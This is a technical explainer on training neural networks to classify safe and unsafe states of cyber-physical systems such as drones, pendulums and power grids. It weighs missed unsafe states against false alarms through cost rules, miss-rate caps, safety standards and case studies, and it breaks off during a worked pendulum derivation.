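# Neural-network classifiers for safe and unsafe states of cyber-physical systems, and the cost of false negatives

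## Safe states, unsafe states and the classifier's job

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose physical parts software controls, such as a drone, an engine controller or a power grid. Its operators want to know at every moment whether its current state can lead to one it must never be in, such as a drone hitting the ground or an engine running on a badly wrong fuel mixture. Calculating this exactly from the equations of motion is often too slow to do while the machine is running. Since 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the answer instead. A small network takes about a millisecond but is sometimes wrong.

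Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, tested the idea on six models, including one of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Seven numbers describe the quadcopter: its rate of turn about each of three axes, its roll and pitch angles, its altitude z and its vertical speed. These numbers and the current operating mode make up the *state*, the values that determine how the system will behave from now on. The model leaves out horizontal position and compass heading because they don't affect altitude. The *unsafe set*, written U, contains the states the system must never enter, here every state with z ≤ 0. The *time bound* T is how far ahead to look, here 15 time units.

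The quadcopter also has two modes. When it climbs to an altitude of 500 it switches to the second mode and its rotor speeds change abruptly; when it sinks to 200 it switches back. (As printed, the equations have gravity pushing the craft upward in the first mode, so the model is a test problem and not a description of a real drone.) Smooth motion broken up by sudden switches is typical of machines run by software, and the standard model for it is the *hybrid automaton*. Phan and colleagues write one as

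M = (Loc, Var, Init, Flow, Trans, Inv).

Loc is the finite set of modes and Var the list of continuous variables, so a state s = (l, x) pairs a mode l with a vector of values x. Init is the set of states in which the system may start. Flow gives the differential equations that govern x in each mode. Trans lists the possible jumps between modes, each with a guard, the condition under which the jump can happen, and a reset, which determines the variables' values after the jump. Inv gives each mode a condition that must hold while the system is in it. A constant whose value is not known in advance, such as the weight of a payload, can be included as a variable that never changes, so that a single classifier covers a family of machines.

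A *trajectory* is one possible future of the system, described by a function ρ that assigns a state to every time between 0 and T. It follows the flow between jumps and respects the guards, resets and invariants. It may begin in any state, not only in Init. A deterministic system has exactly one trajectory from each state, while a nondeterministic system can have several because its model leaves some behavior unspecified, such as exactly when a jump occurs.

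The six models recur throughout the later literature on the method:

| Model | Size | Unsafe set | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 7 variables, 2 modes | Altitude at or below zero | 15 |
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 2 variables | More than 45° from vertical | 5 |
| Spiking neuron | 2 variables, 1 mode | Voltage below the resting range | 20 |
| Cruise control | 3 variables, 6 modes | At least 1 m/s below the reference speed | 10 |
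| Powertrain | 5 nonlinear equations plus a controller, 2 modes | Air-fuel ratio more than 50% off target | 1 |
| Helicopter | 29 variables | Altitude at or below zero | 5 |

### The classification problem

A state is *positive* if the system, starting there, can reach the unsafe set within the time bound. Every other state is *negative*. The task is to find the function F∗ that sorts all states correctly:

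F∗(s) = 1 if some trajectory ρ with ρ(0) = s has ρ(t) ∈ U for some t in [0, T], and F∗(s) = 0 otherwise.

In a nondeterministic system, a state is positive if even one of its possible futures reaches an unsafe state. Unsafe states are trivially positive, so classifying them doesn't require a network, and Phan and colleagues exclude them from the classifier's domain.

The existing technique of time-bounded model checking takes the same automaton, unsafe set and time bound and determines whether any state in Init is positive. It gives one yes or no for the whole system, whereas the classification problem requires one for every state. Anyone who has F∗ can therefore solve the model-checking problem by looking at F∗ on Init. The classification problem is worth solving because, when a bounded model checker finds no positive state, that result covers only the first T time units of runs that begin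 in Init. A gust of wind can push a drone into a state that no planned flight would have visited. An operator may also want to repeat the check continually from the machine's current state, which is called online model checking or predictive monitoring.

The idea of training a network for this job first appeared in *How to Learn a Model Checker*, a December 2017 preprint by Phan, Grosu and colleagues. They said that, to their knowledge, they were the first to link machine learning to model checking in this way. They called the method Neural Model Checking and tried it on the pendulum, the neuron and the quadcopter, all deterministic. In 2018 the same group renamed it Neural State Classification, stated the problem for hybrid automata in general and added the other three models. In both versions, a slow, trusted procedure called the *oracle* labels sample states, and the network learns from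 the labels. Later work kept that scheme and added statistical guarantees. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti review this work in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023).

### Two questions that share the word "safe"

The models described so far include the controller. The drone's automaton includes its flight software, and F∗ describes what will or can happen under that software. A second line of research examines whether the best available control could keep the system out of the unsafe set. Both kinds of paper use the terms "safe" and "unsafe", but they can classify the same state of the same machine differently.

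The pendulum's controller, for example, applies no force when the tilt and the swing speed add up to more than 1.85 and an energy term lies in its middle range. If the pendulum is tilted by 0.4 radians and swinging outward at 1.46 radians per time unit, the controller does nothing and the pendulum passes the 45-degree limit about a quarter of a time unit later, so the state is positive. But the equations of motion imply that a steady control input of 5 would halt the swing at about 39 degrees, after which the ordinary controller could bring the pendulum upright. The same control law applies inputs of that size in other states. The state is therefore unsafe in the first sense and, if the motor can deliver that input on demand, safe in the second.

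The standard treatment of the second question is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) set out in their tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. It treats the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses the control and tries to keep the system out of the unsafe set. The other chooses the disturbance, such as wind, model error or a hostile aircraft, and tries to force the system in. In the tutorial's example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, with one as the control and the other as the disturbance. The disturbance player can react instantly to the control. This assumption covers the worst possible wind for whatever the controller does, even though real wind does not react to the controller.

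The outcome of the game is a yes or a no, and mathematicians have found it easier to compute a number whose sign carries the answer. Let g(x) be a function that is zero or negative inside the unsafe set and positive outside, for instance the distance to its edge. The *value function*, in the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use in *ConDR*, is

V(τ, x) = sup over controls u, inf over disturbances d, of the minimum of g(x(s)) for s in [0, τ].

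Working from the inside out, the formula finds the system's closest approach to the unsafe set during the remaining time τ, minimizes that distance over disturbances, and maximizes the result over controls. If V(τ, x) ≤ 0, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set within time τ whatever the control does. If V is positive, some control avoids the unsafe set, and V gives the margin. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *backward reachable tube*, which covers entry into the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon. A backward reachable *set*, in the stricter usage of Bansal and colleagues, contains only states from which the system is in the unsafe set at exactly the final moment. The tube is nearly always the right object for safety, because a drone crash partway through the horizon is also a failure.

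If both analyses allow the same disturbances and the control player can choose the fixed controller, then every state that no control can rescue is also positive under the fixed controller. As the pendulum shows, however, a different controller can rescue some of the states that are positive under the fixed one. An alarm about the fixed controller may therefore leave time to hand over to a better one, whereas by the time V ≤ 0, no controller can keep the system safe under the worst-case disturbance.

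Researchers began using classifiers in this second field at about the same time. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) describes a method that uses binary classifiers to avoid storing a large table of values. The number of classifiers needed at each time step does not depend on how many variables the state has. The paper also reports a test on a small real quadrotor in a motion-capture room.

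### Why machines seldom compute the exact answer on board

One theoretical obstacle to answering the fixed-controller question is that reachability is *undecidable* for most classes of hybrid automata, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct answer in finite time for every instance. In *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) showed that limiting how far ahead the algorithm must search does not generally remove this obstacle. They studied rectangular automata, a simple class in which each variable's rate of change has to lie between two constants, and found that the time-bounded problem is still undecidable if variables can both rise and fall. Because time is continuous, there is no fixed limit on how many jumps can occur in one second. The proof uses this to simulate, within a bounded time, the whole run of a two-counter machine,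 a simple computer whose halting no algorithm can predict in general.

The same paper shows that the bound does help for rectangular automata in which no variable ever decreases. In these automata, any reachable target can also be reached by a run with a limited number of jumps, and an algorithm can search those runs. The problem can still require a great deal of computation. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that it is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that an algorithm able to guess correctly could solve in exponential time. The quadcopter is well outside this class because its equations are trigonometric and its altitude can decrease.

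Practical tools approximate, and according to Cairoli and colleagues, none is both sound and complete. Some search for a trajectory that reaches the unsafe set, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Others compute a region guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If that region touches the unsafe set, the result is "unknown", which a cautious user treats as unsafe.

The obstacle to using a simulator on board is time rather than undecidability. Undecidability concerns whole classes of automata, whereas a particular deterministic model such as the quadcopter has one future per state, which a simulator can follow to good numerical accuracy. But the simulator has to step through the whole horizon, and a nondeterministic model has many possible futures to examine. A trained network does the same small amount of arithmetic for every state. Cairoli and colleagues also expect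 the network's advantage to be greatest for nondeterministic and random systems. For a small deterministic model with a short horizon, a fast simulator may well keep up.

The best-control question is hard to answer for a different reason. The value function solves a partial differential equation, and the classical method computes it on a grid over the state space. With 51 points along each axis, three variables need about 133,000 grid cells and four need 6.8 million. The quadcopter's seven variables would need roughly 900 billion. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, say such problems become intractable at about five dimensions. The usual practice has been to compute the tube once before the mission, which takes minutes or hours, and look states up in it afterwards, so the table becomes out of date when the wind or the obstacles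 change.

That practice is no longer necessary for systems with few variables. In November 2026, Weekly and Bayen presented a solver for graphics processors in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that recomputes the tube inside a robot's control loop. On a workstation card, it solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 8.9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. On an embedded board of the kind a robot can carry, the solver ran the three-variable problem 66 times a second with 41 points per axis. Weekly and Bayen say that the exponential growth is unchanged, and they name learned approximations among the appropriate tools above four dimensions. So an engineer who wants the best-control answer for a system of two to four variables with known equations may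 not need a network. For larger systems, even the offline computation can fail. Givens and colleagues tested networks on systems of nine and thirteen variables but had no correct answer to compare them with, because nobody could compute one.

### The network and its threshold

The networks in the early papers are *feedforward* networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers in one direction only. The input is the state s, with each variable rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Layer i takes the vector p from the previous layer and returns σᵢ(Wᵢp + bᵢ), where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of offsets called biases, and σᵢ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry. In the design that Phan and colleagues favoured, the last layer uses σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the network's output, N(s), lies between 0 and 1. The *state classifier* is the network together with a *threshold*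 θ, usually 0.5 to begin with. It labels s positive if N(s) ≥ θ and negative otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the labels agree with the oracle's on most examples. These networks are tiny by current standards. Phan and colleagues' standard design has three hidden layers of ten units each, which gives 261 weights and biases for the two-variable pendulum.

Nothing in this construction makes N(s) a probability, so an output of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such states are positive. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier label more states positive.

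### Four outcomes and three error measures

Comparing the classifier's label with the true one gives four possible outcomes.

| | State is positive | State is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier says positive** | True positive (TP) | False positive, or false alarm (FP) |
| **Classifier says negative** | False negative, or missed unsafe state (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same, and in safety work the missed unsafe state is usually the worse one. Measuring it should be simple, but authors divide by different things. With each abbreviation standing for a count of test states, the measures are:

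- *Miss rate* = FN / (FN + TP), the fraction of positive states that the classifier misses.
- *False-alarm rate* = FP / (FP + TN), the fraction of negative states on which it raises an alarm.
- *False-negative share* = FN / (FN + TP + FP + TN), the fraction of all tested states that are misses.

The false-negative share equals the miss rate multiplied by the proportion of positive states in the test set, so it can be low merely because positive states are scarce. The 2017 and 2018 papers both report this share as the "false-negative rate". The 2017 preprint also gives the proportion of positive states in its test sets, which contain 10,000 states each, so readers can calculate the miss rate. If a network misses ten positive states, the false-negative share is 0.1%. The miss rate is then 0.14% for the quadcopter, where 72.19% of test states were positive, and 0.8% for the pendulum, where only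 12.5% were.

Givens and colleagues, by contrast, appear to report true miss rates and false-alarm rates. One of their trial networks classified every state as unsafe, and they list its false-positive figure as 1, which is possible only if they divided by the number of safe states alone. The two conventions can give very different figures. For DeepReach, an earlier neural approximation of the value function, they report a false-negative figure of 1.23% on a six-variable pursuit problem in which 7.4% of the state space is truly unsafe. Under the 2018 paper's convention, the same performance would appear as 0.09%.

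The two early papers are hard to compare even with each other, because one of them has almost certainly swapped its column labels for false negatives and false positives. Both report an accuracy of 97.33% on the quadcopter for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The 2017 paper gives a false-negative share of 1.98% and a false-positive share of 0.69%, while the 2018 paper has these two figures reversed. The results for the neuron are reversed in the same way.

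## Why a missed unsafe state usually costs more than a false alarm

Swapping the two column labels matters because the two errors seldom do equal harm. Suppose the quadcopter is sinking and will hit the ground within 15 time units. If the classifier labels that state negative, no alarm sounds and the flight software keeps issuing the commands that lead to the crash. Now suppose the quadcopter is safe and the classifier labels its state positive. The *fallback* takes over, which is whatever action the designers have chosen for an alarm, such as landing at once or switching to a simpler, trusted controller. The quadcopter loses some time and perhaps the whole delivery, but it can fly again afterwards.

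Phan and colleagues hold that a low rate of misses typically matters more than a low rate of false alarms in safety-critical work. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who design warning systems for drivers and robots, give the usual reason in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*: an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, while failing to give a needed one can be catastrophic.

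A single miss does not always lead to a crash, though, because a monitor checks the state many times a second and may catch the next state while there is still time to act. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, trained detectors to spot short circuits on a simulated 90-kilovolt line from 20-millisecond windows of voltage and current. Their convolutional network missed 10.8% of the windows in which a fault had only just begun, but it detected every fault in the timing test within 40 milliseconds. A simpler linear model, logistic regression, sometimes lost a fault that was still active, and its longest run of consecutive misses averaged 475 milliseconds across the test rounds. The main danger is a run of misses that lasts until the fallback can no longer help. In a nondeterministic system, a state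 is positive if even one of its possible futures reaches the unsafe set, so missing a positive state may also lead to no harm. The expected harm of a miss is therefore the harm that could follow multiplied by the chance that it does.

### The cost rule

Let C_FN be the average cost of a miss and C_FP the average cost of a false alarm, in the same units, and let p be the probability that the current state is positive. Staying silent costs p · C_FN on average. Raising the alarm costs (1 − p) · C_FP. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

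(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, which is the same as p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the classifier should raise an alarm when the probability that the state is unsafe exceeds 0.5. If a miss costs 100 times as much, that threshold falls to 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the operator should accept an alarm about a state that is about 99% likely to be safe. The rule comes from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

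This derivation treats correct decisions as having zero cost, and Elkan warns that people who fill in cost tables that way often measure the entries from different baselines. In a well-known loan dataset he cites, turning down an applicant costs 0 if the applicant would have defaulted and 1 if not, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The same mistake is easy to make with a fallback such as landing the drone, which costs K whether or not the alarm was right. If a crash costs H and landing always prevents it, the alarm is worth raising when p > K/H. Counting the landing cost in both cases matters when K and H are close. It raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5 when H is twice K, but only from 0.0099 to 0.01 when H is 100 times K.

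The rule also needs p to be *calibrated*, so that about one in a hundred of the states given a probability of 0.01 are really positive. A network's raw output is not guaranteed to be calibrated, and the mix of training examples can distort it badly. Elkan proves how to correct a calibrated probability when the share of positive states changes. The correction multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the new overall odds of a positive state and divides them by the old overall odds.

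Suppose a network is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative states, but only 1% of states in operation are positive. If the network is calibrated for the training mix, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 in training but only 0.01 in operation, or odds of 1 to 99. The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore already appropriate for a miss that costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. An engineer who lowered the threshold on the raw output to 0.0099 to account for the higher cost of a miss would be counting that difference twice, as if a miss cost 9,900 times as much as a false alarm.

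### Two classifiers on the same states

Imagine 100,000 states, of which 1,000 are positive, and two classifiers whose error rates mirror each other.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Missed unsafe states | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms | 99 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 98.02% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 91% | 34% |

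Accuracy is a poor guide here, even though it favours A. A classifier that never raised an alarm would score 99%, better than B, while missing every unsafe state. Moving from A to B avoids 19 misses and adds 1,881 false alarms, so B is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 1,881/19 = 99 false alarms. If a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms, the total cost, counted in false alarms, is 299 for A and 1,990 for B. At 100 to 1 the two are nearly level, at 2,099 for A and 2,080 for B. At 1,000 to 1, A costs 20,099 and B costs 2,980.

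The break-even figure depends on how rare positive states are. With these mirrored error rates, it equals the number of negative states per positive state. If only 100 of the 100,000 states were positive, the same two classifiers would break even at 999 to 1, and only about one in 21 of B's alarms would be real. The better classifier for a drone can therefore differ between gusty and calm days.

All of this assumes that someone can supply the cost ratio. In their review *Imbalanced classification*, Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out that in most applications the costs are unknown and experts cannot easily provide them, and that it is sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign them at all. One workaround in the review sets the cost ratio equal to the ratio of the class sizes. In the example above that gives 99 to 1, the ratio at which A and B tie. This is convenient, but it bases the ratio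 on how rare unsafe states are rather than on how much damage a missed one causes.

### Capping the miss rate instead

The main alternative avoids naming a price. The engineer fixes the highest tolerable miss rate, α, and then looks for the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that respect it:

minimise FP / (FP + TN), subject to FN / (FN + TP) ≤ α.

This is the *Neyman–Pearson* formulation, named after the two statisticians who built hypothesis testing on the same idea. A cap of 1% rules out A and allows B, regardless of the cost assigned to a crash. Luo and colleagues state the same condition for warning systems: given that a situation is unsafe, the probability of a warning must be at least 1 − ε. They note that a system that always warns meets this condition for every ε but is useless. The trial network of Givens and colleagues that classified every state as unsafe had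 the same problem. The cap is therefore useful only when combined with minimising false alarms.

The two approaches are similar. Feng and colleagues note that the ideal classifier under a cap also compares the probability with a threshold. This threshold has no simple formula because it depends on how the states are distributed, but once an engineer has found it, the cost rule can be used in reverse. A cap that leads to a threshold of 0.001 on a calibrated probability is equivalent to judging one miss to be as bad as 999 false alarms. People who set a cap because they would rather not weigh a crash against false alarms have still done so implicitly, and it seems worth taking a few seconds to calculate the ratio.

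A cap on the rate of missed unsafe states is also hard to enforce. The natural method is to lower the threshold until the classifier misses no more than, say, 5% of the unsafe examples in the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this procedure 1,000 times, each time drawing 1,000 data points from two overlapping bell curves. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. The error rate in a sample varies around the true rate, so a threshold that only just meets the cap on the sample has a roughly even chance of exceeding it on new cases.

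Their remedy is to hold out some examples of the class whose errors matter most, here positive states, and to choose the threshold by ranking the network's outputs on them. The strictest version sets the threshold at the lowest output among n held-out positive states. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds α is then at most (1 − α)ⁿ. To cap the miss rate at 5%, with at most a 5% chance of exceeding that cap, n must be at least 59. To cap it at B's 0.1% with the same confidence, n must be at least 2,995. If only one state in a hundred is positive, an engineer who samples at random has to label about 300,000 states to find that many.

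### Functional safety and the power grid

Engineers were weighing these two errors long before anyone trained a neural network to detect unsafe states. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes *dangerous failures* of a safety device, which leave it unable to act when needed, from safe failures, which do not. A shutdown valve that sticks open during a gas leak has failed dangerously. If it closes when there is no leak, engineers call the event a *spurious trip*. A missed unsafe state corresponds to the stuck valve, and a false alarm to the spurious trip.

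For safety functions that rarely have to act, the standard sets grades by the average probability of failing on demand. This probability must be below 0.1 for the lowest grade, SIL 1, and below 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for the three grades above it. The standard sets no such limit on spurious trips. Its sister standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, requires designers to specify the highest spurious-trip rate they will accept, and the plant's owner pays for each shutdown and so has an incentive to keep the rate low. This arrangement resembles the Neyman–Pearson formulation because it caps misses and encourages fewer false alarms within that cap.

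If every positive state counted as a demand, A's miss rate of 2% would fall within SIL 1 and B's 0.1% would lie on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. An engineer could not claim those grades from these figures alone, because the standard also covers how a team specifies, builds and checks the device. Also, worn hardware fails more or less at random, whereas a fixed network that misses a certain state will miss it every time the machine returns to that state.

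Power-grid engineers have their own words for the trade-off. *Dependability* means that the protection never misses a fault, and *security* means that it never disconnects a line without cause. Oelhaf and colleagues turn the usual cap around: they fix a budget for false trips and then minimise missed ones. This is a reasonable choice where, as they point out, an unnecessary trip can disconnect healthy equipment or interrupt the transfer of power. For their best detector, a gradient-boosted tree (a model that adds up many small decision trees), the results show what each tightening of the budget costs:

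| Budget for false trips, per window | Windows of a developed fault that the detector missed | Episodes with at least one false trip after the fault had cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 11.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.575% | 0.2% |

Cutting the budget a hundredfold multiplied the missed share by more than 200. The last column also shows that a rate per window can be misleading. After a fault had cleared, the tree raised a false alarm in only 0.14% of windows, but an episode contains several hundred overlapping windows, so about one episode in nine had at least one false alarm. Classifier B's 2% would look far worse to a pilot who counts alarms per flight. The evidence on false alarms is incomplete because the data set contains only simulated faults. It includes no harmless disturbances, such as the surge when a transformer is switched on, which are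 a well-known cause of false trips.

The same budget can imply very different trade-offs between misses and false trips. At 1 in 1,000, the tree's threshold was 0.137 and the logistic model's was 0.871. If the calibrated scores are accurate probabilities, the tree's threshold implies that a missed window is about six times as bad as a false trip, while the logistic model's implies that a false trip is about seven times as bad as a miss. An operator who set the budget without looking at the thresholds would not know which trade-off was in force.

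In *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026) assign one penalty to each cyberattack that a detector misses and another to each false alarm. They add the penalties to the running costs of the generators concerned, and an optimiser decides how much power each generator supplies. The idea is sound, but the penalties are not estimates of damage. The researchers tried a range of values and kept whichever gave the cheapest schedule. They also divide each generator's penalty by the total for all generators, so the charges always add up to the same sum. A detector with half as many errors in the same proportions would therefore save nothing. The largest saving over their baseline was 0.2% on one data set and 0.07% on the other.

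A detector can also make one kind of error more often than the other without anyone intending it. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), the strongest model missed 3.5% of real attacks and mistook 19.7% of natural disturbances for attacks. When the researchers compressed the input data to eight numbers, misses rose to 17.9% and false alarms to 63.3%. They attribute this pattern to a bias towards the most common class, which was attacks. If natural disturbances had been the most common class, the same bias would presumably have produced more misses.

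### When the fallback is not safe

A cost ratio of 100 to 1 is plausible only if the fallback is safe enough. Suppose an unneeded fallback has probability q of causing the same kind of accident that the alarm is meant to prevent. Then a false alarm costs at least q times as much as a miss that ends in that accident, and the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. In the example of A and B, B's advantage disappears once q reaches 1 in 99, because the 1,881 false alarms that it adds to A's 99 then cause as many accidents as its better detection prevents. Anyone who argues for B therefore has to know that interrupting a machine that is operating safely causes such an accident less often than that.

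The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how badly this assumption can fail. The aircraft's MCAS control function pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a single sensor gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died in the two crashes. MCAS was conventional software, not a neural classifier, but in the terms used here it acted on a false positive, and its intervention destroyed the aircraft. Boeing's designers had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a wrong activation.

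A learned fallback may also be unsafe. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, built a grid controller in which a classifier checks each proposed action and, if it labels the action unsafe, substitutes one from a second learned policy. They note that a voltage violation can occur if the classifier accepts an unsafe action, or if it rejects an action and the substitute is unsafe. Their mathematical bound on violations assumes that the substitute would itself pass the classifier, although the controller checks only the original proposal. In their training runs, the substitute policy was not yet reliably safe during the first 1,000 steps, so an alarm in that period did not guarantee a safer action.

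### When people stop listening

Many alarms go to a person rather than an automatic controller, and people who have experienced many false alarms respond late or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and a small amount of it is enough to overturn the case for B. If operators act on every alarm from A, they deal with 980 of the 1,000 positive states. B flags 999, so they must act on at least 98.1% of its real alarms to do as well, without knowing which ones are real. If they respond only as often as past alarms have proved true, they deal with about 335 positive states under B and 890 under A. An automatic fallback removes the delay, but an operator frustrated by false alarms can still switch it off.

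Some designers have gone too far in avoiding false alarms. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement at each change. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to intervene. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay out of concern that false alarms might cause extreme and needless manoeuvres.

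The system gave the operator no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the system planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had ruled out full braking where that could merely soften a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline imply that braking at 7 m/s², the system's maximum, from the moment it registered the emergency would have brought the car to her at roughly 18 mph. (This ignores the time that brakes need to take hold and the system's own limit on how abruptly it could apply them.)

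The system labelled objects on the road and the one-second delay was a fixed rule, so this was not a neural state classifier either. The delay was only one of several causes, since the system had already failed for more than four seconds to predict the pedestrian's path. Still, the case shows what can happen when designers treat false alarms as the main danger and rely on a person to make up for the misses. A miss seemed less serious because someone was believed to be watching the road. Uber later changed the system to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

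The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking addresses both missed hazards and false alarms. Cars must brake for vehicles ahead at speeds of up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. They must also pass two false-activation tests, in which the car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. In each test, the car may brake at most 0.25 g harder than the driver does. These tests can catch a crude fault, but a few runs through two staged scenes are not enough to estimate how often a car will brake unnecessarily in a year of driving.

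In November 2026 the agency proposed moving carmakers' deadline for meeting the rule from September 2029 to September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). This would also delay the false-activation tests, which are part of the same standard. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had progressed less than expected and that the extra time would help make the systems reliable and trusted by drivers. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and said that it puts road users in further danger. Morrison emphasizes what drivers will tolerate, while the campaigners emphasize the crashes that better brakes would have prevented in those two years.

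## Labelling and sampling states for training

Applying the cost rule or the cap on the miss rate requires knowing which states are truly positive. For a new machine nobody knows this, so an oracle has to label the states one at a time. Phan and colleagues usually labelled 20,000 states to train a network and 10,000 more to test it. For the helicopter and the powertrain, they used up to a million training states. The engineer chooses the oracle and the states it labels. A mistake in either choice can reach the running system undetected, because the test data often contain the same mistake.

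### Choosing an oracle

A simulator is enough to label the states of a deterministic system. It follows the one trajectory that starts in state s and labels s positive if that trajectory enters the unsafe set by time T. Phan and colleagues built their simulator on ode45, a MATLAB routine that solves differential equations with a variable step size.

Simulators are also the practical choice for machines that are too complicated for exact analysis. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know from which states a walking robot can make an emergency stop. Cutting the power would make the robot fall, so it has to run a stopping controller instead. They simulated that controller from each sampled state and checked whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling, hitting something or overstraining a joint. On the real robot,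 every label would require a trial, some trials would end in a fall, and nobody could place the robot directly in an arbitrary mid-stride state.

Sun and colleagues' simulation includes random disturbances, so a state can pass one run and fail the next. They simulate the stop once per sampled state and rely on the network to average over many similar states, which lets it learn a probability of success. Cairoli and colleagues instead simulate many trajectories from every state of a random system, and far more for the test states, where they want a nearly exact answer.

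Nondeterministic systems need a different kind of oracle, because a state can be positive even if a thousand simulated runs from it stay out of the unsafe set. A single run that enters the set does prove that the state is positive. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that estimate the set of reachable states from finitely many trajectories. These methods are easy to run in parallel and work on almost any model, but their guarantees for a finite sample are limited.

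Cairoli and colleagues list falsifiers, such as Breach and S-TaLiRo, which can only prove a state positive, and tools that over-approximate the reachable states, such as SpaceEx and JuliaReach, which can only prove it negative. An engineer who uses a falsifier also needs a tool that can prove states negative, because otherwise the cautious rule of treating "unknown" as unsafe would label every state positive.

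### What dReal proves

For nonlinear hybrid automata, Phan and colleagues used dReal, a solver that determines whether a formula about real numbers can be true. Their formula states that some trajectory leads from s into the unsafe set within time T. Brihaye and colleagues showed that no algorithm can settle every such question exactly, even with a time bound, so dReal solves a slightly easier problem.

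Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked out the theory. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- *unsat*: the formula is false. This answer is exact.
- *δ-sat*: a loosened version of the formula is true, in which every condition may be off by up to δ. The condition x = 0, for instance, becomes |x| ≤ δ.

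If the formula is false but its loosened version is true, the solver may return either answer. This small tolerance makes the problem decidable for formulas with trigonometric functions and well-behaved differential equations, if every variable has a bounded range. Solving it can still take a very long time.

For each state s, Phan and colleagues first ask the solver whether s can reach the unsafe set. If the answer is unsat, s is certainly negative. If it is δ-sat, they check the negation, that s cannot reach the unsafe set. An unsat answer to this second query proves that s is positive. If both answers are δ-sat, the state is undecided. They planned to label such states positive, but none occurred in their evaluation.

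The solver also needs a limit on the number of jumps between modes. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, define "safe" as safe within a bounded time and a bounded number of jumps. If the system can jump more often than the limit allows, a state with a valid proof of safety can still be positive. The limit therefore has to exceed the number of jumps the system can make before T.

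### The pendulum by hand

The inverted pendulum is simple enough to label without a computer. Let θ be its angle from the vertical in radians, ω its angular speed and u the control input. Phan and colleagues' equations are

θ′ = ω, ω′ = sin θ − u cos θ.

While |θ| + |ω| is at most 1.85 and the energy term is in its middle range, the controller applies u = (2ω + θ + sin θ)/cos θ. Substituting this into the second equation cancels the sines and leaves

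θ″ = −2θ′ − θ.

This is the equation of a spring with just enough damping to prevent oscillation. Suppose the pendulum starts at a positive angle a and swings outward at speed w. Then

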